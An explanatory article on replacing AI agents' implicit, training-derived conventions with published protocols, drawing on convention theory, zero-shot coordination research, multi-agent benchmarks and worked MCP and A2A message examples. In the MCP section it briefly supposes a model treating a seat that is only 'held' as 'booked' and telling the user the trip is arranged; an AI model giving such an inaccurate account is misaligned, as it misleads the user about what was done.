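# Published communication protocols as a replacement for shared implicit conventions among AI agents

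## What a convention does and what a protocol can put in its place

A communication protocol for AI agents is a published set of rules that specifies which messages agents may send, the form and order of those messages, and their effects. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works on a task by choosing its own actions. Two well-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025 to let agents find one another and delegate tasks.

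Agents that work together face many choices where any option would do, provided that their choices are compatible. Examples include whether a date puts the day or the month first, which agent tries again after a lost connection, and whether silence means consent. Copies of one model often match on such points without discussing them, because they share a training source (the same base model, data or training run) and have the same habits. Agents from different developers may have habits that clash, which causes miscoordination, a failure in which the parties want compatible outcomes but don't reach them. A protocol could help by putting the answers in a document that every developer can read. How much it can help depends on what function the shared habits served, a question that philosophers and game theorists studied long before language models existed.

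### Coordination games and conventions

Two friends want to have dinner together but cannot reach each other beforehand. They can go to Luigi's or Fabio's, and they like both equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) assigns each friend a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. This is a coordination game, in which several joint outcomes are good and each party does well only if the parties' choices fit together. Comparing the restaurants doesn't help, because the right choice for each friend depends on what the other does.

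Two parties can coordinate by making different choices. If a phone call drops, one person should call back and the other should wait. They get a busy signal if both call, and neither hears from the other if both wait. Software agents have the same problem whenever a connection fails and either side could retry.

Now suppose Luigi's is next door to the office where both friends work. Each may go there simply because it stands out and presumably stands out to the other as well. Such an option is called a focal point, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A focal point helps only people who notice the same things, so this one wouldn't help a third friend who has never seen the office.

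After a few Fridays at Luigi's, each friend goes there because the other will. They now have a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in his book *Convention* (1969). On his definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if these five things are true, and are common knowledge in the population:

1. Everyone follows the regularity.
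2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in about the same way.
4. Everyone wants universal conformity, given that all or all but one conform.
5. Some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would want all to follow, if all or all but one were following that one instead.

Fabio's would have served just as well, which makes the habit of Luigi's arbitrary. Neither friend gains by going to Fabio's alone, which keeps the habit going. Nobody had to propose it or agree to it. (Lewis's final version tolerates occasional exceptions.)

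Common knowledge is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose Luigi's closes for repairs and each friend separately sees the notice on the door. Both know about the closure, but neither knows that the other knows, so each has some reason to go and wait outside Luigi's in case the other turns up. If they had read the notice together, each would also know that the other knew, that the other knew they knew, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes the same regress with a couple, Robert and Liz, who lose each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will, which depends on how confident she thinks he is about her.

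Critics have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's analysis, including the common-knowledge requirement. Tyler Burge's 1975 objection fits trained agents unusually well. He argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists, as an isolated society does when it believes its language is the only possible one. Language models can be in a similar position. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a game in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 settled on opposite readings of one signal, each treating its own as the usual or natural one. Here, "implicit convention" covers such cases and means a convention that no document states and that agents mostly acquired in training. This definition is looser than Lewis's, since a trained network may follow a convention without representing any expectation about its partner.

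### How training produces arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest demonstration. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score nothing unless they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1.0 to each player, and the other is worth 0.9.

The usual way to train agents for a cooperative game is self-play, in which one learning process controls both players and reinforces whatever scores well. In the lever game, self-play settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers and scores 1.0 every time, but which lever it settles on varies by chance between training runs. In a test called cross-play, researchers pair agents from two separate runs. Each agent pulls the lever it learned, the levers match one time in nine, and the expected score falls from 1.0 to 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. *A New Formalism,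 Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a physical example, in which robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right around each other crash half the time when paired across training runs.

Hu and colleagues wanted agents that could work with a stranger at the first meeting, which they called zero-shot coordination. They asked what learning method designers should all agree to use if they can't consult each other about particular games. Their answer, Other-Play, changes the training so that an agent can't rely on its partner breaking ties in the same way. It uses the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. During training, it pairs the agent's strategy with a randomly relabelled copy of itself and maximises the average score over all the relabellings.

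In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine 1.0 levers among themselves. A player who always pulls one particular 1.0 lever is therefore paired with a partner who pulls one of the nine at random, and this strategy averages 0.11. No other lever pays 0.9, so every relabelling leaves that lever in place, and a strategy of pulling it averages 0.9. Other-Play therefore picks the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose.

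A published rule does better still. If it specifies lever 4, one of the nine, and both agents follow it, they score 1.0, as in self-play, even though they have never met and share no training.

| How the two agents come to choose | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Self-play, paired with the training partner | 1.0 |
| Self-play, paired across separate runs (cross-play) | 0.11 |
| Other-Play, paired across separate runs | 0.9 |
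| Published rule naming one 1.0 lever, both following it | 1.0 |

The score in the last row drops quickly, though, if agents don't always follow the rule. Suppose each agent follows it with probability q, independently, and otherwise pulls one of the nine levers at random. The expected score is then q² + (1 − q²)/9, which is 0.83 at q = 0.9 and 0.33 at q = 0.5. The rule beats Other-Play only if each agent follows it at least about 94% of the time.

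Other-Play is no longer recent, but its results show how large the problem can be in a game with more structure. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints; a perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues started from the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. Its agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners (self-play) and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method (cross-play). Adding Other-Play left the self-play score at 23.93 and raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether a card was playable gave a cross-play score of 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

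Other-Play did less well in the later *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), which used a different underlying algorithm. There, it raised the Hanabi cross-play score only from 4.02 to 8.61. The paper's own method reached 21.64 by widening the set of relabellings to any that preserve the score of good strategies, even if they alter the game.

Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem with Other-Play. Sometimes several incompatible strategies do equally well by its own measure, and the method provides no way to choose among them. Muglich and colleagues mention a small example with two levers and two rounds. Players who happen to match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works if both players follow it, and relabelling the levers never turns one plan into the other. Two agents can therefore train correctly by Other-Play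 and still learn different plans.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by giving all players the same tie-breaking function in advance, and proved that the result is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it. They then concluded that the framing was wrong, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary tie-breaks agreed beforehand. That conclusion holds if the aim is to imitate how strangers reason, but engineers have a different aim.

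For engineers, an arbitrary answer that everyone has agreed on in advance is exactly what a protocol is for.

### What a protocol needs in order to replace a convention

A protocol that agents follow is itself a convention in roughly Lewis's sense. Its choices are often arbitrary, and each party follows it because the others do. Unlike an implicit convention, which consists of habits left over from training, it is written in a document that a newcomer can find.

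Some Hanabi players already publish their conventions and teach them to others. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied games from an online platform whose community does this. They calculated how often each play should fail if players took hints only at face value, and found that actual plays failed less often, by 26 percentage points. The figure doesn't separate what players learned from the written system from what they picked up while playing, but it does show that players use taught conventions with many different partners.

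A document can replace an implicit convention only if it covers the choice at hand and both sides have adopted it, interpret it the same way, follow it, and can rely on each other to follow it. The rule "pull lever 4" shows how each of these five conditions can fail.

Coverage fails if lever 4 jams and the rule names no substitute. The agents then fall back on their habits. Eight of the levers that pay 1.0 still work, so agents that trained separately pick the same one one time in eight and score about 0.13 on average. Adoption fails if one developer has never heard of the rule or uses a rival document that names lever 7.

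Reading the rule is riskier. Lever 4 from the left is lever 7 from the right, and many programmers count from zero. Two agents that follow different readings never match, so they score 0, which is worse than having no rule. Treutlein and colleagues' analysis depends on the players having no shared labels for the levers, which makes the rule impossible to state.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) offer some encouraging evidence on a related question. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, they built 22 variants of Other-Play, kept the 11 that played competently, and paired the resulting agents in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. But one team wrote all the variants, changing details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, so the experiment did not test whether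 separate teams might misunderstand a written specification of the method.

Publishing a specification doesn't ensure conformance, which means that implementations do what it specifies. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued against Lewis using the example of a circle of friends with a rule about thank-you notes that few of them still follow. She thought the rule was still a convention, but Lewis's definition implies that it isn't. Whether or not it counts as a convention, a rule that few people follow gives nobody much reason to rely on it when coordinating with others.

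Each agent still needs to count on the other to use the protocol, and a game from Hayler and colleagues shows how confident it must be. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free by switching on a light, or she can pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a net 5. If Bob reads the light as she intends with probability p, and otherwise guesses wrong, the expected payoff from signalling is 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75. So even if a published code for the light is clear, adopted by both and correctly implemented, Alice should ignore it unless she has good evidence that Bob uses it.

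The same arithmetic suggests that the endless regress of common knowledge isn't needed in practice. Alice needs only enough confidence for the stakes involved. Publishing a specification makes its text public, much as reading the notice together did for the two friends, but it doesn't show who has adopted it. Agents need another sign of adoption, such as an exchange of version numbers when they connect.

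### Delivery, form and meaning

A message between two agents can succeed in three respects. It can arrive intact. It can have a valid form, with the right fields and data types, which software can check against a machine-readable description called a schema. And both agents can take it to mean the same thing.

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted the features of 18 agent protocols by whether they handle delivery, form or meaning. They found growing support for delivery and form, but little for clarifying or confirming meaning. They say MCP and A2A ensure that a message is well formed, but not that two agents interpret it the same way. In their example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield was meant.

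*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a request for a flight to New York "next Tuesday". The request names its sender, its receiver and the task, and any program that knows the format can parse it. But it doesn't specify the airport or, arguably, the date. The receiving agent can guess, ask or refuse. If it guesses, it relies on habit. An agent with the same training as the sender may well guess the same airport, and then nobody notices that the message was incomplete.

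A valid message is weak evidence that two agents interpret a protocol the same way. If they number a row of ten levers from opposite ends, "Pull lever 4" can arrive intact, pass a check that the number is between 1 and 10, and still send them to different levers. Tests that use copies of one model will tend to miss this fault, since both copies are likely to count from the same end.

### An illustration with ten choices

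In an invented example, a task contains ten independent choices on which two agents must match, and one mismatch ruins it. Without a protocol, two copies of one model match on each choice with probability 0.9, and two different models with probability 0.6. The same-model team then succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the mixed team with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The same-model team is only 1.5 times as likely to match on each choice, but about 58 times as likely to complete the task.

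Now a specification settles eight of the choices, and the probability that both agents conform, and therefore match, is 0.99 for each of the eight. The same-model team then succeeds with probability 0.99⁸ × 0.9², about 75%, and the mixed team with probability 0.99⁸ × 0.6², about 33%.

| Choices the specification settles | Same-model team | Mixed team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.6% | 58 |
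| 6 | 62% | 12% | 5.1 |
| 8 | 75% | 33% | 2.25 |
| 9 | 82% | 55% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The protocol helps both teams, and it narrows the gap between them when the gap is measured as a ratio. In percentage points, the gap first grows from 34 with no specification to about 50 when the protocol settles six choices, and it is still 42 when the protocol settles eight. The early gains go mostly to the team that was already nearly coordinated, because the mixed team starts so low.

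Any remaining gap comes entirely from the choices that the specification leaves out. With eight choices settled, the ratio of 2.25 is 0.9² divided by 0.6². Better conformance can't remove it, because even if both teams followed the eight rules perfectly, the mixed team would succeed 36% of the time and the other team 81%. Settling the last two choices would help the mixed team far more than perfect conformance to the first eight.

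The illustration's most doubtful assumption is that agreement on one choice is independent of agreement on the others. Real habits are correlated, so a pair of models that agrees on one formatting question probably agrees on the next. In the extreme case where two different models match either on everything or on nothing, they would succeed 60% of the time without a protocol, instead of 0.6%. The illustration also treats all ten choices as equally hard, but a specification may well settle the easy ones and leave the hard ones. If different models match only 30% of the time on each of the two remaining choices, the mixed team's success rate falls from 33% to 8%, with the same specification and conformance.

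## How much coordination a shared training source supplies

The illustration with ten choices used invented match rates. Experiments rarely measure real match rates for each choice, but they do show how well copies of one model do when they can't communicate, and how much worse a team does when its members are different models.

### Copies that cannot communicate

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 language models on a set of one-shot games. Two copies of a model see the payoffs and choose at the same time, with no messages or earlier rounds. The prompt tells each copy that the other player is the same model.

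The study's score is 0 when the players' joint payoff equals that of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 for the best joint outcome and −1 for the worst. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players want to match but prefer different options. Matching on A gives the first player 3 and the second 2, matching on B gives them 2 and 3, and a mismatch gives both 0. In the baseline equilibrium both players randomise and get 1.2 each on average, or 2.4 together, which scores 0. Two copies that always pick A get 5 together and score 1, while two players who always mismatch score −1.

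Of the two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Scores were similar whether the players had two options or ten. The 11 open-weight models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, mostly beat the baseline in games that reward matching, but by smaller and less consistent margins than the commercial models did.

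Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B did badly in anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions. All three scored below −0.5, as one would expect when the players are copies of the same model. If each copy independently picks A with probability p, and B otherwise, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half and is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. Copies can do better only if something distinguishes them, such as one being Player 1 and the other Player 2, and they share a habit about how to use that difference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so it presumably used a difference of this kind.

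The dropped phone call is a game of this kind, so a published rule that the original caller redials would also help a team of agents that all run the same model.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tried games between two teams of two or three interchangeable agents, using only the open-weight models. When agents had two actions to choose from, the best score in the coordination game was 0.13. With three actions, nearly every model scored below the baseline in nearly every type of game.

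Shared training may not explain the high two-player scores. If one matching outcome scores higher than the others, any competent player will pick it, whoever trained the partner. Telling a model that it is playing with a copy of itself may also change how it plays. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) reports that the effect of similarity signals on choices varies widely between models. Because every pair in the two-player study consisted of copies, that study can't show whether mixing models lowers scores.

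Copies of the same model don't always share a convention. In the light-signal game from Hayler and colleagues, published in November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself by consistently using the light to mean "cat". When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance, it paid to reveal the animal in about 5% of cases, down from 75%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal conveyed nothing. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine games when paired with their own copies. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the games, and programs written by the same model on separate occasions often clashed.

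### Copies that can communicate

Most working agents can send each other messages. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues tested such agents in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026), using a survival game called ALEM. Three agents, a warrior, a forager and a miner, explore up to nine levels over at most 10,000 steps. They gather resources, make tools, trade, build and fight. Any agent can attempt another's speciality, but on the Hard setting these attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

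Some of the trees, rocks, building sites and creatures need more than one agent. In a synchronous task, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. To mine a block together, they must stand on different sides of it and face it. Some synchronous tasks give no reward to an agent who tries alone, while others give a small reward for acting alone and a larger one for acting together. In a handover task, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a short window, at most six steps on Hard. These requirements change every episode, so agents can't memorise them.

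A team earns the reward for an achievement once per episode, if any agent unlocks it. The coordination score is the percentage of the 159 points for joint achievements that the team earns, and the base score is the percentage it earns of the other 217 points. On Hard, teams of three copies averaged 6.9% on coordination across 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 17.5%, about level with agents trained on the game for a billion steps. Three of the researchers played one session as a human team and scored 18.9% in just 455 steps. GPT-5.4 came second on base tasks with 11.8%, but scored only 4.2% on coordination.

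By default, agents can broadcast a message of up to 400 characters each turn. Tessera and colleagues removed this channel for two models on Hard:

| Same-model team | Coordination, with messages | Coordination, without | Base, with messages | Base, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

Without messages, Gemini copies kept 30% of their coordination score and Gemma copies kept 43%. These figures may overstate what shared habits supply, because the game describes teammates' positions and the requirements of nearby targets. But shared habits may also help copies communicate, by leading a copy to read a vague phrase as the sender meant it. I think most of the coordination in these teams depends on communication, with shared habits helping to an unknown extent.

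Written rules mattered at least as much. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination when its prompt explained the game but not the joint tasks, and 8.8% when the prompt also explained how joint tasks work and identified which nearby targets needed several agents. The agents could send messages in both cases. Most of the added text states facts about the game, such as how many agents a tree requires, rather than settling arbitrary choices. Without that text, though, a common training source and an open channel produced almost no coordination.

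### Mixed teams with the same rules and format

Tessera and colleagues then ran six mixed teams on Hard. They compared each team's score with the average its three members achieved when each played with two copies of itself. All six teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The losses ranged from 1.3 points, for a team of three Gemma models of different sizes, to 6.9 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two Gemma models. Base scores rose in five of the six teams, and by 1.1 points on average across all six.

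All the scores were low, so the 3.3-point loss from mixing models was about a third of the average baseline coordination score of 9.6. Removing messages from a same-model team lowered the score by 57% for Gemma 4 31B and 70% for Gemini.

These teams already had much of what a protocol provides. Every agent received the same rules, list of actions and reply format, and could broadcast to the others. The loss occurred despite this common interface.

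Under those rules, agents still had to settle which target to go for, who stands on which side, and whether to act on a numbered turn or on a signal. Tessera and colleagues found that models handle these choices differently. Gemini coordinated timing in 35.7% of its messages and Gemma 4 31B in 21.7%. In its private notes on Hard, Gemini wrote turn-by-turn plans 12.4% of the time, and Gemma almost never did. Both models asked questions in fewer than 2% of messages. These figures come from same-model teams, so they show that the models have different habits, but not that the differences made mixed teams fail.

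The evidence for the deficit itself is limited but fairly consistent. It comes from one game and six teams, two of which contain the same three models in different roles. The all-Gemma team played 20 episodes and the others played 10 each. Gemini's score of 17.5 is used in four of the six baselines, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13.5 to 21.5. If its true score were 13.5, all six teams would still score below their baselines, by 2.4 points on average. Tessera and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence, and they tested no Claude models.

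### Conventions, ability or roles

Differing conventions are the obvious explanation for a deficit in mixed teams. But unequal ability among the models, or the assignment of particular models to particular roles, could also produce one, even if all the models shared the same conventions.

Unequal ability alone can make a mixed team score below the average of same-model teams. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, and model i does its part with probability aᵢ, independently of the others. Three copies of model i then succeed with probability aᵢ³, and a mixed team with probability a₁a₂a₃. That product is the geometric mean of the three same-model success rates, so it is below their ordinary average unless all three rates are equal. A harsher assumption is that the weakest member sets the team's score.

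The table compares both assumptions with the results. I treated coordination scores as if they were success rates and calculated the mixed-team scores from the published differences.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Average of same-model scores | Geometric mean | Weakest member | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
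| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Same three models, Gemini as miner | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The geometric mean predicts an average deficit of 0.9 points, about a quarter of the actual deficit. The models are probably good at different tasks, which would raise this prediction. The weakest-member assumption predicts 4.0 points, more than the actual deficit. Unequal ability might therefore account for a small part of the loss or nearly all of it, depending on how ALEM's tasks combine the agents' efforts.

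Ability would also explain why base scores rose. One agent is often enough to unlock a base achievement for the whole team, so a team with varied strengths has more chances to unlock one. Joint achievements give a weak member more opportunities to make the team fail.

Results from other tasks fit this account. In *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues gave two agents half the information each and let them talk until they had an answer. Pairs of different models did better than the average of what their two models achieved when each was paired with itself. That makes sense if the stronger agent can do most of the reasoning once it has the facts, whereas in ALEM no agent can act in a teammate's place. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (June 2026) compared mixed and same-model teams at equal cost on work tasks and found that mixing models helped on some tasks and hurt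 on others, with the largest losses in software engineering.

One member can also worsen a mixed pair's outcome without any clash of conventions. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (April 2026), larger models cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma with their own copies and with each other. Every pairing that included one particular 8-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection, because that model defected and its partner defected in response.

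In ALEM, it matters which model plays which role, at least for the one set of models that played in two arrangements. Gemini and the two smaller Gemma models scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 after all three changed roles and Gemini became the miner. That 3.6-point gain is larger than the average deficit from mixing models, although with ten episodes per arrangement, much of it could be due to chance. Three models can fill three roles in six ways. The arrangement makes no difference to a same-model team, but a mixed team that played only one may have had an unlucky one.

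*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that models with a common origin share conventions. In debate teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, pairs from the same family agreed more than pairs from different families in every combination. ALEM's all-Gemma team also had the smallest loss. But the team with the largest loss consisted entirely of Google models, which counts against a simple explanation based on common origin.

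The best evidence for a clash of conventions is still Hayler and colleagues' light-signal game, because reading a light as "cat" or "dog" takes no skill. Different models read the lights in incompatible ways and scored well below the guaranteed payoff of 5. The game shows that clashes happen, but not how much of ALEM's deficit they cause, and the ALEM data can't separate their effect from that of unequal ability.

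A better experiment seems feasible. Wolski and colleagues removed incompetent agents before pairing the rest, so that a poor result would be evidence about conventions. The equivalent in ALEM would be a team of models with similar coordination scores, such as Gemma 4 31B (8.8), Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (8.7) and Qwen3.5 122B-A10B (8.3), playing in all six role arrangements. An average well below 8 would be hard to attribute to a weak member or an unlucky role assignment. Models with equal totals may still be good at different tasks, so the result wouldn't be conclusive.

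### Newer models

Comparisons of mixed and same-model teams have not kept up with new model releases. ALEM's mixed teams used models from February to April 2026, and most of the models in Hayler and colleagues' cross-model tests are older. Hayler and colleagues tried a few newer models in the light-signal game, with inconsistent results. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

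*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, but only with copies of the same model. Four agents each received a small arithmetic task and a storage space that the prompt presented as their own, although all four shared it. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents had to report the product of two numbers, C_A and C_B, but one could work out only C_A and the other only C_B.

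Success depended on two working habits, saving intermediate results and checking the storage again before answering. Some models saved their results in every run and others in none, so a team that mixed the two would presumably fail whenever a model that did not save held a needed half. GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs when the prompt included a sentence telling them to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without it. An independently built version of the experiment gave the same two figures.

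The agents also needed to recognise each other's entries, which was easier because the task text named the numbers C_A and C_B. The other two agents were given no names for their numbers. In one run, each had to find the eighth term of a different sequence, and both saved their answer as "eighth_term", so one overwrote the other. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents that share storage separate namespaces, which would have prevented this.

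## How MCP and A2A fix message formats, capabilities and task states

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Book a flight to Springfield on 14 December." At least two American cities called Springfield have a commercial airport, one in Missouri (airport code SGF) and one in Illinois (SPI). The assistant can't issue tickets itself, but it can use MCP to call a booking tool that an airline provides. It can also use A2A to hand the whole job to an AI travel agent, which might then call the airline's tool through MCP.

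Both specifications use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option. A developer can count on other people's software only to meet the requirements. Where a specification recommends or permits something, or doesn't address it, behavior depends on the habits of developers and models.

### The request in MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the AI application that talks to it. Here, the user has already connected the assistant to the airline's server, so the client knows where to send messages. It starts with a request called `tools/list`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, defines a tool by a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs, with an optional schema for its output. The airline's entry might look like this:

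```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Book a seat on a scheduled flight",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "destination": { "type": "string", "description": "City or airport code" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Departure date, YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["destination", "date"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
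    "properties": {
      "reference": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["reference", "status"]
  }
}
```

Without this entry, the assistant would have to guess whether the airline calls its field `date`, `departure_date` or `when`, and whether the day or the month comes first. The entry specifies the field name and date format for any model that reads it. The model still has to choose which tool to use, even if the user has connected two airlines that both call their tool `book_flight`. In that case, the specification recommends only that the client tell the tools apart, for instance by adding a prefix to each name.

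The client then calls the tool:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_flight",
    "arguments": { "destination": "Springfield", "date": "2026-12-14" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "assistant", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": { "form": {} } }
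    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block contains the protocol version and the client's abilities, which here include showing the user a form. In the July version, every request carries this information, so any copy of the server can handle the request without knowing about earlier messages (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

"Springfield" is a string, so the call is valid. The specification allows the server to pick an airport, ask the user or return an error.

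To ask, it returns a result of type `input_required`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "airport": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Which Springfield?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "code": { "type": "string", "enum": ["SGF", "SPI"] } },
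            "required": ["code"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "c3ByaW5nZmllbGQ"
  }
}
```

The client shows the form and then repeats the original call with a new `id`, the user's answer and the `requestState` string. That string holds whatever the server needs to resume the call, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) definition of this result forbids clients to read or change it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) rules for questions to users allow the server to send a form only to a client that has declared support for forms.

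An error is one such way. MCP has two kinds. A protocol error, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, comes back as a numeric code that a model probably can't do much about. A tool execution error, such as a departure date in the past, comes back as an ordinary result with an explanation, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
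  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Springfield matches two airports: SGF and SPI." }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

The form goes to the user, while the error goes to the assistant's model, which may check with the user or simply try again with SGF. By using one or the other, the server's developer decides, perhaps without thinking about it, who chooses the airport.

The airline could instead tighten its schema to accept only three-letter airport codes, so the model would have to pick one before making the call. If it fills in SPI without asking, the call is valid and the server can't tell that the user's request was ambiguous. The stricter schema moves the guess from the server to the client. That may well be an improvement, because the assistant has seen the conversation and may know where the user's family lives, but it still has to guess or ask the user.

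If all goes well, the server returns something like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "{\"reference\": \"QX7T2M\", \"status\": \"held\"}" }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "reference": "QX7T2M", "status": "held" },
  "isError": false
}
```

"Complete" means only that the call is over. The user may still not have a ticket, because an airline may hold a seat for a day and release it if nobody pays. A model that treats "held" as "booked" will tell the user that the trip is arranged. The airline could restrict the schema to the values "held" and "ticketed" and explain them in the description, but the explanation would be ordinary prose, which each model interprets for itself.

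The specification's weather example has the same weakness. Its output schema requires the temperature to be a number but mentions Celsius only in the description, so a server that reported a 72°F day as 72 would pass the check.

Paying for the held seat takes a second call, and MCP has had no sessions to link the two calls since its July version. MCP recommends that the server return an identifier for the model to pass back in the next call, and that the tool's description state how long the identifier lasts. In the protocol, the identifier is an ordinary string, and no standard field indicates that a seat is on hold until Friday.

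### The request in A2A

In A2A, the assistant is the client and the travel agent is the server. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque, meaning they work together without seeing each other's memory, plans or tools. The assistant therefore can't inspect the travel agent to find out which Springfield it is referring to.

Every A2A server must publish an agent card, a file that describes the agent. A client can fetch it from a fixed path on the server's domain (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`), find it in a registry or have its address set in advance. A short card for the travel agent, with the address left blank, might be:

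```json
{
  "name": "Example Travel",
  "description": "Books flights and hotels",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "...", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-flight",
      "name": "Flight booking",
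      "description": "Finds and books scheduled flights",
      "tags": ["travel", "flights"],
      "examples": ["Book a flight to Helsinki on 3 March"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The card specifies where to send the request, which version of the protocol to use and which connection methods the agent supports, in order of preference. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) points out that a client agent reads the `skills` list when deciding whether to send any work at all, so the example prompts function almost as advertising. The card doesn't guarantee that "books" means the same to both agents.

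A skill also has less structure than an MCP tool. It lists the kinds of content the agent accepts, such as plain text, but has no schema for the fields of a request. The assistant can therefore send the user's sentence almost as it stands:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Book a flight to Springfield on 14 December" }]
  }
}
```

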